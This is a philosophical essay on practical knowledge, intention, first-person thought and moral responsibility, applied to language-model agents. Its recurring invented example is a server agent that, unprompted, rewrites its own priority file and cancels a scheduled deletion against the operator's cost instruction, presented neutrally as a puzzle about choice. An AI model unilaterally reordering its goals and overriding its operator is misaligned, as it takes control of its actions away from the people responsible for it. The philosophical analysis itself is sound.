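# Practical self-knowledge and autonomous choice in artificial agents

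## What does it mean to ask whether a machine chooses?

Practical self-knowledge is the knowledge that agents have of their own intentional actions. A man filling a kettle to make tea can say what he is doing and why without having to infer it from watching his hands. He can also question his aims, such as whether making tea matters more right now than answering the door, or whether his job is worth having. Many philosophers tie moral responsibility to these two capacities, mostly with adult humans in mind.

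Companies now run programs that work on a task unsupervised for hours, and such a program may have permission to rewrite the notes that contain its own priorities. When it changes its priorities and acts on the change, it is natural to say that it chose to. That may mean very little, since a chess program also chooses its moves. Or it may mean that the program knew what it was doing and acted on a goal it had set for itself, which is closer to what people mean when they hold a colleague to a choice.

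### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can operate without human guidance. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds this usage "oddly weak" and illustrates why with a self-driving car. The car's software picks the lane, the speed and the moment to brake, often in situations that no designer foresaw. But the people who built the car set the goal that makes one manoeuvre better than another, which is to reach a destination safely and efficiently. Totschnig points out that they could equally have programmed it to knock over all the stop signs in an area or to burn its fuel as fast as possible. A car that did either without human guidance would be just as autonomous in the engineers' sense. Operational autonomy is therefore the ability to work without human guidance towards a goal that someone else has fixed.

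Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "autonomy". Kant spoke of the capacity to "give oneself the law", which matches the word's Greek roots, *auto* (by oneself) and *nomos* (law). Totschnig uses the term "full autonomy" for deciding for oneself what one's goals or principles will be. His example is an agent that decides, by itself, to devote its efforts to attaining knowledge or realising justice. The human counterpart is a woman who gives years to a political cause, then drops it to dedicate her life to her family.

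Nearly every planning system sets goals of some sort, but this does not make it fully autonomous. A car that detours round an accident has the ring road as its goal for ten minutes, but only as a means. The definition of full autonomy concerns the final goal, the one an agent pursues for its own sake. Totschnig applies this distinction to a 2004 model by Witkowski and Stathis, who required an autonomous agent to set its own agenda of goals. Their model also gives each agent a preference ordering that determines which goals it will pick. The agenda changes but the ordering does not, so Totschnig classes these goals as subordinate. Against most earlier writers on the long-term risks of AI, he argues that a machine could rationally change its final goal as well, though he claims only that this is possible in principle, not that engineers can build such a machine today.

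In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, Tollon borrows a similar pair of terms from Johnson and Noorman, who distinguish an engineering sense of autonomy from a moral sense, the capacity to choose freely how one acts. Johnson reserves the moral sense for human beings. A traffic light and a traffic officer do the same job at a junction, but on her view it would be a mistake to treat them as morally the same. Tollon objects that the moral sense brings the whole dispute about free will into the discussion of machines. Totschnig's definition concerns where an agent's goals come from, so one can at least start with it without entering that dispute. The words "for oneself" in the definition are difficult, however, because people get their first aims from parents, schools and biology, and a further account is needed of when such an aim has become a person's own.

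### What responsibility requires

Someone is morally responsible for an action, in the sense at issue here, if others can fittingly praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that philosophers usually recognise two conditions for this, each necessary and together sufficient.

The control condition requires that the agent had enough control over what it did. It would be unreasonable to blame a commuter for breaking a stranger's glasses if the crowd shoved him into the stranger, but blame can be reasonable if he broke them while barging through to get a seat. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the difference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* offers a partial answer, based on one standard notion, that control means the agent could have done otherwise. Rival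 theories describe control differently.

The epistemic condition requires that the agent was suitably aware of what it did and of the act's moral character. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems not to be to blame, even though he controlled his finger. He knew that he was pressing a button but not that he was starting a treadmill with someone on it, and the act was wrong only under the second description.

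Several kinds of awareness may matter to whether John is to blame. Besides knowing what he is doing, he may need to foresee the consequences, though philosophers disagree about whether he must foresee a broken arm or only that somebody might get hurt. He may also need to grasp the act's moral significance. Some philosophers hold that he must think "this is wrong", while others hold that thinking "this will hurt Mary" is enough. They also disagree about whether he must believe he had an acceptable alternative, such as leaving the button alone. Ignorance does not always excuse him. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign explaining the button, most philosophers would trace his blame to that earlier carelessness.

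The awareness that responsibility requires may also fall short of knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a Mr Dorfman who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so his belief that the powder is arsenic is true but isn't knowledge, yet he seems no less blameworthy. On some views, an artificial agent could therefore meet the epistemic condition without knowing, in the strict sense, what it is doing. Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent must have the relevant beliefs consciously in mind when it acts. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food isn't thinking about the allergy, but many people would still blame her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, a minority of philosophers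 treat awareness as one component of control or deny that responsibility has a separate epistemic condition.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "The backup finished without", a model might give "errors" 70 per cent, "incident" 10 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step that engineers call sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A reply of a few hundred words is the outcome of several hundred such draws, and the same opening text can lead to different replies on different runs. (Engineers can also set the software to take the likeliest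 token every time, which removes most of the variation.)

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. After this stage, the model will continue whatever text it is given, whether a recipe or a quarrel. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They adjust the same weights using example conversations and scores, some from people and some from automatic checks, to make the kinds of replies they want more probable. If a model reliably produces cautious text about other people's property, that tendency came from one or both of these stages. The weights do not change during ordinary use.

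Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The model produces only text, so it uses a tool by writing a command in an agreed format. An ordinary program recognises the command, executes it and adds the result to the end of the text, and the model continues from there. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message or a person or program stops it.

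Two more kinds of text steer the cycle: the operator's standing instructions and the agent's memory. The instructions appear at the start of the text on every run and set the agent's role and limits. Memory is needed because the weights do not change and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The agent therefore writes anything that must last from one day to the next to a file, which a later run loads. Consumer products now routinely carry context from one session to the next. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam) describes OpenAI's Dots, agents with their own cloud computer and browser that continue with a project after the user has left.

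All this makes it harder to say what such an agent's goal is. In Totschnig's picture of artificial agents, a "utility function", a formula that assigns a value to every outcome, fixes the goal. A language-model agent usually contains no such formula for its task. What it pursues at a given time depends on the operator's instructions, the contents of its files, and the tendencies that training left in its weights, and these can conflict.

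Agents of this kind already complete sizeable pieces of work alone. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents finished, on their own, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those hours measure human labour, not the agent's running time, which can be much longer. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports that, according to a Monks executive, the marketing company has left coding agents unattended for 36 to 48 hours at a stretch. Both are examples of operational autonomy. Monks' staff write the requirements before a run begins, and the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that "people still set our research priorities".

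### The server agent

In an invented case, that last arrangement is slightly looser. A small company stores records for its customers and runs a language-model agent, the server agent, on its machines. The operator's standing instruction is to keep computing costs low. The agent also has a file of its own priorities, which loads at the start of every run and which the operator lets it edit. "Save money" is at the top of the file, with "protect customers' data" beneath it.

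One night a routine job is due to delete a batch of old backups at three o'clock to free storage space. At half past two the agent checks the batch and finds several customers' records that have no other copy. The model produces a few lines comparing a month's storage cost with the loss of those records, followed by two commands. One rewrites the file so that "protect customers' data" ranks above "save money", a change nobody had requested or ruled out. The other cancels the deletion. In the morning the operator finds a higher storage bill and a new line in the log: "I cancelled the 3:00 deletion because protecting customers' data matters more than saving money."

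The line in the log is accurate, but it doesn't show that the agent knew what it was doing, because a technician could have written the same line from the command history. The man with the kettle knows what he is doing by intending it, which is practical knowledge. His visitor has to look, and so has only observational knowledge. We can't tell from the log's wording which kind of knowledge the agent had, or whether it had either. John's problem of descriptions also applies here. "Running a command", "cancelling a deletion" and "protecting customers" all describe the same event, and an agent might know that it is running a command without knowing that it is protecting customers.

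Another question is whether the new ranking was the agent's own. The agent wrote it without being prompted, but the operator had supplied the file and the permission, and post-training may have made this particular reversal likely months before that night. It is also unclear whether the edit changed one of the agent's final goals or only a note about how to serve one.

Whether the agent chose is a separate question. Suppose that at the decisive point the model gave a probability of 80 per cent to a token that led to the cancellation and 20 per cent to one that let the job run. If the night were replayed a hundred times from that point, the records would be gone by morning in about twenty of the replays. If there was a choice, was it in the random draw, the probabilities, the lines of comparison that came before them, or the working of the whole system?

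We can also ask whether the server agent deserves praise or blame. Customers whose records survived may well be grateful, but one who had asked the company to erase her data would have a grievance, and it is not obvious to whom she should bring it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) argues that legal and moral agency can exist separately, so a court might some day hold such a system answerable without settling what it deserves. The moral question is whether the server agent had the kind of control that the barging commuter had and the kind of awareness that John lacked, and whether having both would be enough for it to deserve praise or blame.

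## What is practical knowledge of one's own action?

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the modern form to the idea that people know what they are doing by intending it, without having to look. In *Intention* (1957), she asked what separates an intentional action from other things people do, such as sneezing or treading on a stranger's foot. She argued that the difference can't be some extra feature present at the time, such as an inner push of the will. Her answer starts from a question one can ask the person acting and the replies that person can give.

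### The question "Why?"

On Anscombe's definition, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. In that sense, the question is a request for a reason for acting. If someone asks why you knocked a cup off the table, "Because I was startled" is a good answer, but it gives a cause rather than a reason. Anscombe couldn't define the sense as a request for a reason for acting, because "reason for acting" was part of what she wanted to explain. She instead defined it by distinguishing replies that show the question applies from those that show it doesn't.

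A person who is asked why he is doing something refuses the question if he replies that he did not know he was doing it, or that the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of a leg on the edge of sleep. He does not refuse it by replying "For no particular reason." A man who says he is doodling through a meeting for no reason is still doodling intentionally.

People can accept the question "Why?" about an act under one description and refuse it under another. In Anscombe's best-known case, a man is working a hand pump. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, filling a house's tank and, because the water is poisonous, poisoning the people who live there, as he wants to. Asked why he is moving his arm, he can reply that he is pumping. Asked why he is pumping, he can reply that he is filling the tank, and if he is candid, further questions will lead him to the poisoning. Each answer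 supplies the next description, and the last gives the intention with which he does all the rest. Anscombe concluded that he performs one action, which is intentional under all four descriptions. He is also contracting certain muscles and perhaps beating out a rhythm with the handle, but if you ask why he is doing that, he can say that he hadn't noticed.

Anscombe then changed the case so that the man knows about the poison but is indifferent to it, and says that he was only doing his job of pumping. She held that this sort of answer does not reveal an intention to poison anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) instead counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, even though he did not intend to. On both views he knows that he is poisoning people, even if he denies that this is his aim. Knowing that one is doing something is therefore not enough for intending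 it.

### Knowing without looking

Anscombe called people's knowledge of their intentional actions "non-observational". She introduced the term with a simpler case, people's knowledge of some of their own bodily movements. Most people can tell with their eyes shut that they have just bent a knee, without working it out from anything. Similarly, a woman opening a window can say what she is doing without checking.

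*Acting as a Reason*, a paper on practical knowledge, gives an example that shows why the source of the knowledge matters. Someone sits on his phone and dials a friend's number without realising it. He isn't calling her intentionally, as Anscombe's rule about "I did not know I was doing that" would predict. When he hears the ringing, he comes to know that he is calling someone, but the call still isn't intentional, because he found out about it as anyone else in the room could have.

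It is harder to explain how such knowledge can extend beyond the body. The opening of a window is an event in the world, and a jammed frame could prevent it. Anscombe considered and rejected the idea of dividing the knowledge in two, so that the woman knows her intention from the inside and learns by looking whether the window is moving. The woman claimed to know that she was opening the window, not that she was performing an inner act that sets her arm moving. Anscombe's slogan was "I do what happens", which *What am I and What am I doing?* connects with her separate claim that the word "I" does not refer to anything.

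### The shopper and the detective

Her solution starts with an example. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his basket. At the end the two lists may be identical. But if the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he picked up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he corrects it by going back for butter. It would be absurd for him to change the list to "margarine" instead. If the detective wrote "butter", however, the mistake is in his list, and he should correct it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

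Anscombe thought that practical knowledge relates to action roughly as the shopper's list relates to the basket. Borrowing from Thomas Aquinas, she described it as "the cause of what it understands", whereas observational knowledge derives from the thing known. She meant a cause in Aristotle's "formal" sense, the thing that makes something the kind of thing it is, rather than an earlier thought that sets the limbs in motion.

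*Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* (Schwenkler, 2015) gives the example of a woman, Vashti, who is moving her hand, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and getting her daughter's breakfast. These are parts of a single activity because she does each for the sake of the next, and that order depends on how she understands what she is doing. Nothing in the motion of her hand or in the egg unites them. Without her understanding, the same movements would no more amount to making breakfast than accidental scratches on a wall amount to a sentence.

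David Velleman, one of the philosophers who built a rival theory, complained that knowledge of this kind is "epistemically mysterious". If Vashti's thought doesn't derive from what her hand is doing, it is hard to see why the two should agree. Schwenkler answers that they agree because the thought guides the hand. She strikes the egg, sees that it hasn't cracked, and strikes it harder, because she takes herself to be cracking it. This requires her to look at the egg, so Schwenkler gives up the idea that practical knowledge must be independent of perception. He keeps the idea that practical knowledge, unlike the detective's knowledge, helps to bring about what it represents.

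Anscombe's readers still argue about what she thought an agent knows when the action fails. She imagined writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and remarked that her knowledge would have been the same even if the chalk had left no mark. Many have concluded that practical knowledge is in some way independent of what happens. Ozaltun argues that this misreads the remark, and that Anscombe meant knowledge of what happens. *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter, 2022) discusses Kim Frost's interpretation, which treats the remark as partly an opponent's view and holds that only the writer's capacity stays the same. Frost's position seems better, whatever Anscombe intended. If no words appeared, she wasn't writing on the board, and nobody can know something false. Similarly, the shopper's list is still in order when the shop has run out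 of butter, but it doesn't give him knowledge that he is buying any.

### Deciding and predicting

A year after *Intention* appeared, Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart drew a related contrast in "Decision, Intention and Certainty" (1958), between two ways a person can become certain of what he will do. He can look at the evidence, including his own past behaviour, as he would to predict what a friend will do. Or he can make up his mind, in which case his certainty rests on his reasons for doing the thing and he needs no evidence that he will do it. They argued that someone who foresees his own act purely on evidence is treating it as to some degree outside his control.

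*Prediction and Decision* (2026) expresses a similar contrast as a difference between two questions. Take a woman playing draughts with her young nephew. She can ask whether she will lose, and study the board for an answer. Her sister could ask the same thing about her and use the same evidence, and each would end up with a belief. She can also ask whether *to* lose. What bears on that is how upset the boy has been all day, or whether he'd notice, and when she settles it she has an intention. Her sister can give advice, but she can't settle it for her. Once the woman has decided, she has a view of how the game will end, just as if she had predicted it. (Philosophers dispute whether she could still be deciding if she had already predicted her own choice.)

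Anscombe agreed that we tell an expression of intention from a forecast by the kind of justification the speaker would give. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* suggests that she didn't build on this at the start because it relies on the notion of a reason for acting, which she explained only later, through the question "Why?". At the end of the book she returned to the subject of the future and noticed that someone can intend one thing while predicting the opposite. A prisoner can be determined not to talk under torture and also be as sure as he can be that he will. He isn't contradicting himself, because he reached his resolve and his forecast in different ways.

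### Is an intention a belief?

Velleman's theory tries to make practical knowledge less mysterious by treating an intention as a self-fulfilling belief. He argued that people want to know what they are doing, and that they can satisfy that want by doing what they already expect to do. Once a man walking down the street believes he is on his way to the post office, he has a new motive for going there. This would also explain why people who forget what they came into a room for tend to stop.

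The way people talk about their plans gives the theory some support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a statement of belief, and "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. But many self-fulfilling beliefs are not intentions. A nervous speaker may blush because she expects to, without intending to. Velleman can reply that her blushing doesn't come from a wish to do as she expected. But then the belief alone doesn't distinguish her from the man going to the post office, who does act from that wish.

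Kieran Setiya's account keeps the belief but drops the desire for self-knowledge. He argues that someone who acts for a reason believes that she is doing this thing for that reason, and that the belief itself moves her to do it. He then has to explain what entitles her to the belief before there is any evidence for it, since nobody is entitled to believe that he will be promoted merely because confidence would help. Setiya's answer is that she knows how to do the thing, which is why an experienced cook may be sure that she is making a soufflé when a beginner may only hope so. This answer suits cases like cooking, but the account also requires that a belief can move someone to act without a separate desire, which many philosophers deny.

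Both theories also have trouble with the shopper who picks up margarine instead of butter. If his intention is a belief that he is buying butter, he has made a mistake in judgement as well as in performance, and Anscombe insisted that the mistake was only in performance. A belief theorist can accept the extra mistake and say that the natural way to correct this special kind of false belief is to change what is in the basket. That seems defensible, but it builds the shopper's direction of fit into the belief, and part of the theory's appeal was that it needed only ordinary belief.

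Sarah Paul takes the opposite approach. As Kearl (2023) summarises it in *What we know when we act*, Paul holds that an agent knows what she has decided to do and infers that she is now doing it, perhaps with the help of background beliefs about how reliably she carries out her decisions. For example, Vashti knows she has decided to make a soufflé and believes she usually does what she decides to do in the kitchen, so she infers that she is making one. Paul thinks such knowledge is useful but isn't what makes the action intentional.

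On this view, an agent's confidence can vary with her record of success, as it should. The view also places the direction of fit in the intention, where it seems to belong, and treats the agent's belief about her action as an ordinary belief that she should revise when the facts contradict it. Anscombe would have objected, rightly, that this brings back the division between an inner intention and an outer event, but Paul's supporters can answer that the division does no harm if the inference is quick and usually sound. A more serious difficulty is that an onlooker whom Vashti has told of her plans could make the same inference. Only the way Vashti knows her own intention would then be special to her, and the inference takes that knowledge for granted.

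### The carbon copier

Frey (2023) counts Velleman, Setiya and Michael Thompson among the philosophers who hold that intentional action requires the agent to know of it, and names Keith Donnellan and Donald Davidson as early opponents. Davidson's counterexample is a man pressing hard on a sheet of paper to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom of the pile and has no confidence that it is. Davidson argued that if all ten come out legible, the man has certainly made them intentionally.

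The example doesn't trouble Paul, who expects an agent to be unsure when success is uncertain. It is awkward for anyone who thinks intending to do something involves believing that one is doing it, since the man has the intention without the belief. A belief theorist could say that he intends only to press hard and hopes for ten copies, but that sounds strained if making ten copies is his whole aim.

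Thompson replies, as Shepherd and Carter report it, that practical knowledge concerns actions still under way. A real copier would check the bottom sheet and, if it was too faint, go over the page again until he had his ten copies. He would know throughout that he was making them, even if the first attempt failed. He would be limited to one try only in unusual circumstances, such as a threat from the mafia, and Thompson suggests that pressing on the page would then be like buying a lottery ticket. Will Small compares the copier to an unfit novice who attempts a four-minute mile. Either would succeed only by luck, and people don't intentionally do what they achieve by luck.

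Thompson's point about trying again seems right for most actions, since a person's grasp of what she is doing often includes a readiness to correct it. But some actions allow only one attempt, and for those the reply depends entirely on the comparison with luck. Davidson never said how likely the man was to make ten legible copies, and if he succeeds half the time, he isn't much like someone with a lottery ticket.

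### Intentional action without knowledge

Shepherd and Carter fill this gap with an example from baseball. In 2003 Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, against .263 for the average major-league player. Suppose that he believes, as he swings, that he is getting a base hit, and that he does get one through exquisite control. They argue that he got the hit intentionally, because he brought it about through years of practice and his success rate can't be put down to luck. They also argue that he did not know he was getting it, because he fails nearly two times in three and so could easily have had the same belief and been wrong.

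The second step relies on the common view that a person who knows something could not easily have been mistaken about it. Shepherd and Carter note that the argument also works on other theories of knowledge. Ernest Sosa's theory requires that a true belief come from a reliable ability to form true beliefs. Shepherd and Carter suggest that such an ability would have to be right closer to nine times in ten, while Pujols is right fewer than four times in ten. Another theory requires that a person who knows something be able to rule out the relevant alternatives, and a batter in mid-swing can't rule out a catch.

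Shepherd and Carter argue that intentional action tolerates more risk of failure than knowledge does. They think everyday actions show this too, not just those of elite athletes. In their example, Beth, who hates mess, intends to crack her eggs without any running down the side of the bowl. She often fails, but when she succeeds, she does so intentionally. In a later book, Schwenkler accepts that someone can act intentionally without the reliability that knowledge requires, but calls the circumstances "decidedly unusual". Shepherd and Carter have the better case here, since much of daily life consists of things people can do fairly well but not reliably.

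Small answers with Anscombe's own idea of practical knowledge. He holds that an agent who knows what she is doing knows that it will be no accident if she succeeds and that only an accident would make her fail. But Pujols can miss without any accident, since a batter can do everything right and still be out. Carlotta Pavese proposes instead that the agent needs to know only that success is sufficiently *likely*. Shepherd and Carter reply with the example of Ticha, a good basketball player who underrates herself. She has an even chance of making a shot but thinks it is one in four. They argue that when she makes it, she does so intentionally, even though her belief about the odds is false and so can't be knowledge.

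Someone could still keep the strict principle by denying that Pujols intentionally gets any of his hits, or by allowing that a person can know something by a method that fails most of the time, but neither option seems worth taking. A weaker requirement, that an intentional agent knows what she is doing under *some* description, is more promising. Pujols knows that he is swinging at the ball, and the copier knows that he is writing on a sheet of paper. Davidson accepted a requirement of this kind, and Setiya has defended one. Shepherd and Carter leave it undecided, noting that habits and very fast skilled reactions might be counterexamples.

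Knowledge may also be typical of intentional action without being necessary to it, just as it is true that cats have tails even though some Manx cats don't. Schwenkler takes this view. He thinks that when someone acts intentionally without knowing it, some special circumstance must explain why. Shepherd and Carter themselves treat control as central and suggest that knowing what one is doing often improves that control.

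Kearl argues that intentional action requires a different kind of knowledge, which forms part of an ability and which the agent may be unable to put into words. Billy, a competent cyclist, says that you begin a right turn by steering right, but he begins his own by steering left, as cyclists do. He turns intentionally even though his account of what he does is false, because he has the knowledge that is part of his ability to cycle. A beginner at darts who hits the bullseye with his first throw does not hit it intentionally. Kearl's view is plausible about cycling, but such knowledge does not provide the awareness that responsibility seems to require. John was able to press the treadmill's button, but he thought it was a light switch.

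### Three marks to look for in a machine

If people can act intentionally without knowing that they are doing so, then an artificial agent's ignorance of one of its acts would not show that it lacks practical knowledge in general. A single correct report would not show that it has any, either. An investigator would have to look at how the agent behaves over many tasks, especially when something goes wrong. Anscombe's account suggests three signs to look for.

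One is that when the act and the intention don't match, the agent corrects the act. Suppose that the server agent's command to cancel the three o'clock deletion had produced an error message. If the agent had tried another command, it would have been correcting the act to fit the plan, as the shopper does when he goes back for butter. If it had changed its plan to read "let the deletion run" only because the deletion was still going to run, it would have been correcting the plan to fit events, as the detective does with his list. Trying again is not much evidence by itself, because a thermostat also corrects the room and not its setting, yet it has nothing like Vashti's order of means and ends. A technician could test whether the server agent had such an order by rerunning the night with one change to the lines of comparison, so that they listed a second copy of the customers' records elsewhere.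 If the agent still cancelled the deletion to save the only copy, those lines were probably not guiding what it did.

Another mark of practical knowledge is that it does not come from reading a record of the action. This is harder to establish in a language model, because its own earlier commands are part of the text it continues. When the server agent wrote "I cancelled the 3:00 deletion", it may have known this only from reading that text, like the man who learns from hearing his phone ring. If a different model given the same text could report the act and the reason for it just as well, we'd have no evidence that the server agent was doing more than reading. Researchers have also begun to insert text into a model's replies to test whether it can tell that the words are not its own.

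Reading a text to settle what to do, though, is not observation in the relevant sense. The shopper reads his list this way to settle what to buy, and the server agent does the same when it loads its file and acts on the line "protect customers' data". An agent that goes through its command history to report on the night is reading as the detective would. If Schwenkler is right that practical knowledge can draw on perception, checking afterwards that the job had gone from the schedule would not show that the server agent lacked such knowledge either. On Paul's view, we would expect the agent to infer what it was doing. We would then need to ask how it knew what it intended, and whether it could have known this in a way not open to the technician.

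The remaining mark is that the agent can disown what it did not mean to do. By cancelling the deletion, the server agent also kept the records of a customer who had asked the company to erase them. If the operator asks why it kept her data against her wishes, and her request was nowhere in the text the agent had to work with, the right reply is that it didn't know it was doing that. But the agent did know about the storage bill, because it had compared a month's storage cost with the loss of the records. Like the man at the pump who was only doing his job, it could truthfully say that running up the bill was not its aim, but not that it was unaware of the cost. To pass this test, an agent must accept the question "Why?" where it applies and refuse it where it doesn't. An agent that produced a reason for every description put to it would fail, and so would one that denied everything awkward.

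## Does knowing one's own action require a sense of "I"?

The server agent's log entry begins with the word "I". That is little evidence that the agent has any idea of itself, since a ticket machine can display "I am out of order" without one. But when the man with the kettle says "I'm making tea", he represents himself as himself, not merely as the man in the kitchen or under his own name. Philosophers call this a first-person or *de se* representation, and some think nobody can know an action as their own without one.

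### Sugar on the supermarket floor

John Perry gave the standard example in "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit, but he never caught up. Then he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his trolley.

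Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", which stands for different things depending on who uses it, where and when. Perry called the "I" in his belief an essential indexical because replacing it with a name or description leaves his stopping unexplained.

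An artificial agent could be in the same position. Suppose the company runs twenty agents, and a warning appears in their shared log: "Agent 14 is about to delete the only copy of a customer's records." If the server agent is Agent 14 but cannot connect that name with itself, it might send Agent 14 an urgent message and go ahead with the deletion.

In the same year David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows that both gods exist and what each does, but Lewis argued that he might still not know which one he is. The gods have ruled out every world but their own and still have something to learn, which conflicts with our usual view of information as ruling out ways the world might be. Lewis concluded that to believe something is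 to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain or living in a world where it is raining.

### The obstacle to a responsible machine

In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) apply the idea of first-person representation to machines. They examine the usual conditions on moral responsibility and ask which ones an AI system could not meet even in principle.

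Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller begin with control, by which they mean reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. If someone is drowning, a responsible agent must be able to detect that she needs help and do something suitable, such as raising the alarm. They answer the objection that no machine has a sensor for moral facts by saying that people don't have one either. We can tell that a swimmer needs help because she shouts and waves, and a machine can detect those signs too.

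A machine might detect all this and still not be aware of it as a reason to act. The epistemic condition requires this awareness, which they take to be a kind of belief. They define a belief as a state that the believer draws inferences from, is disposed to report and uses to guide action. They see no reason why a machine couldn't have such states, whether or not it has conscious experience.

They also see no obstacle to a machine having most of the awareness that a responsible agent needs. Trading programs already forecast the results of alternative actions, such as buying and selling. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think a machine could represent an act's moral character with just a function that assigns "right" or "wrong" to each pairing of an action with its circumstances, and that it could correct the function from feedback. This seems insufficient, since a system could label acts "wrong"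 without grasping what is wrong with them. But a critic would have to explain what this grasp consists of and why training couldn't produce it.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that the remaining kind of awareness, awareness of the act itself, includes awareness of oneself as the one performing it. In their example, Marta believes that people infected with COVID-19 should stay at home. She takes a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose, looks in the mirror in bad light, sees no change and leaves for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that she is the Marta in question, she now knows that Marta is going out infected, but not that she herself is. They conclude that she isn't responsible for going out infected.

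The example doesn't quite fit the premise. Marta knows that she herself is going to the cinema, but she lacks a fact about her health. Perry's supermarket case is better because Perry didn't know that he was the one making the mess, and he wasn't making it intentionally until he realised this.

Finally, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that no amount of ordinary information could supply what Marta lacks. They replace Lewis's gods with two robots. C3PO names the events around it aloud, and R2D2 only beeps. Both robots know every fact about their surroundings, including that C3PO is talking, but C3PO still can't deduce "I am talking". A name tag wouldn't help, because C3PO would have to know that the tag was its own. Whether a machine can be a responsible agent therefore depends on what it takes to have first-person representations, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think nobody has a satisfactory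 theory of that yet.

### Consciousness, survival or nothing special

Some philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and François Recanati, explain first-person representation by appeal to conscious experience. A person in C3PO's place, with the same knowledge, would have no trouble telling which of the two robots she was. Her experience might explain this, but so might her control. She could decide to stop talking and find that the talking stopped, and a robot might be able to do that as well. If the appeal to consciousness is right, we can't say whether the server agent could know the cancellation as its own act, because nobody knows what a system needs in order to be conscious. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller complain that this approach explains one mystery by a greater one.

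Sebastián has proposed elsewhere that the most basic first-person states get their content from their role in self-maintenance. Living things act to preserve the conditions of their own existence, and a hungry animal doesn't have to work out whose hunger it is before it eats. He and Rudy-Hiller see no objection in principle to a self-maintaining machine. The server agent is a poor example, since the operator supplies its power and restarts it after a crash. On this theory it could probably know only that *the server agent* had cancelled the deletion. But the theory seems to tie first-person thought too closely to survival, because an agent with no tendency to preserve itself would still need to tell its own commands from Agent 13's.

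In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that Perry's example is one instance of a much more general phenomenon, in which explaining what someone does requires knowing how she thinks of a person or thing. A reporter desperate to interview Mark Twain may walk straight past Samuel Clemens because she doesn't know that they are the same man, and explaining her mistake doesn't involve the word "I". If they are right, the server agent needs no special kind of representation to know that it cancelled the deletion. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that the common reluctance to hold machines responsible would then be unjustified, at least if the rest of their argument is sound.

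Perry's defenders can answer that the cases differ. The reporter needs only one more belief, that Clemens is Twain, but any chain of beliefs about who is who must eventually connect to the thinker's own limbs. Cappelen and Dever can say that the chain ends in an ability to act, not in a further belief. They seem right about simple acts, since someone reaching for a cup doesn't have to specify whose arm is to move. But when information arrives under a name, like the warning about Agent 14, the agent also needs to apply it to its own commands. Whatever we call this link, engineers can look for it by checking which commands the warning changes. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of 25 models internally mark messages in their own role, which may be a component of the link.

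### A name on the wrist

In "The First Person" (1975), Anscombe argued that "I" does not refer to anything. If it did, she reasoned, nobody who thinks "I" could pick out the wrong person. She then imagined losing all sensation of her body and still thinking, "I won't let this happen again." If "I" referred to something even then, she argued, it would have to be something like Descartes's immaterial soul, which she found unacceptable. Many philosophers reply that "I" follows a simple rule: it refers to whoever uses it. They argue that this rule guarantees that "I" picks out the right person without requiring a soul.

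In *What am I and What am I doing?*, Rachael Wiseman argues that critics who concentrate on blocking this argument overlook its connection with Anscombe's account of action. She draws attention to an imaginary society that Anscombe describes in the same essay as the argument. Everyone there has a letter from B to Z on his chest and back, where he can't see it, and the letter A on the inside of his wrist. People use the letters B to Z to report on one another and "A" to report on themselves. If B says "A opened the window", his report is true if B opened it, as it would be if he had said "I".

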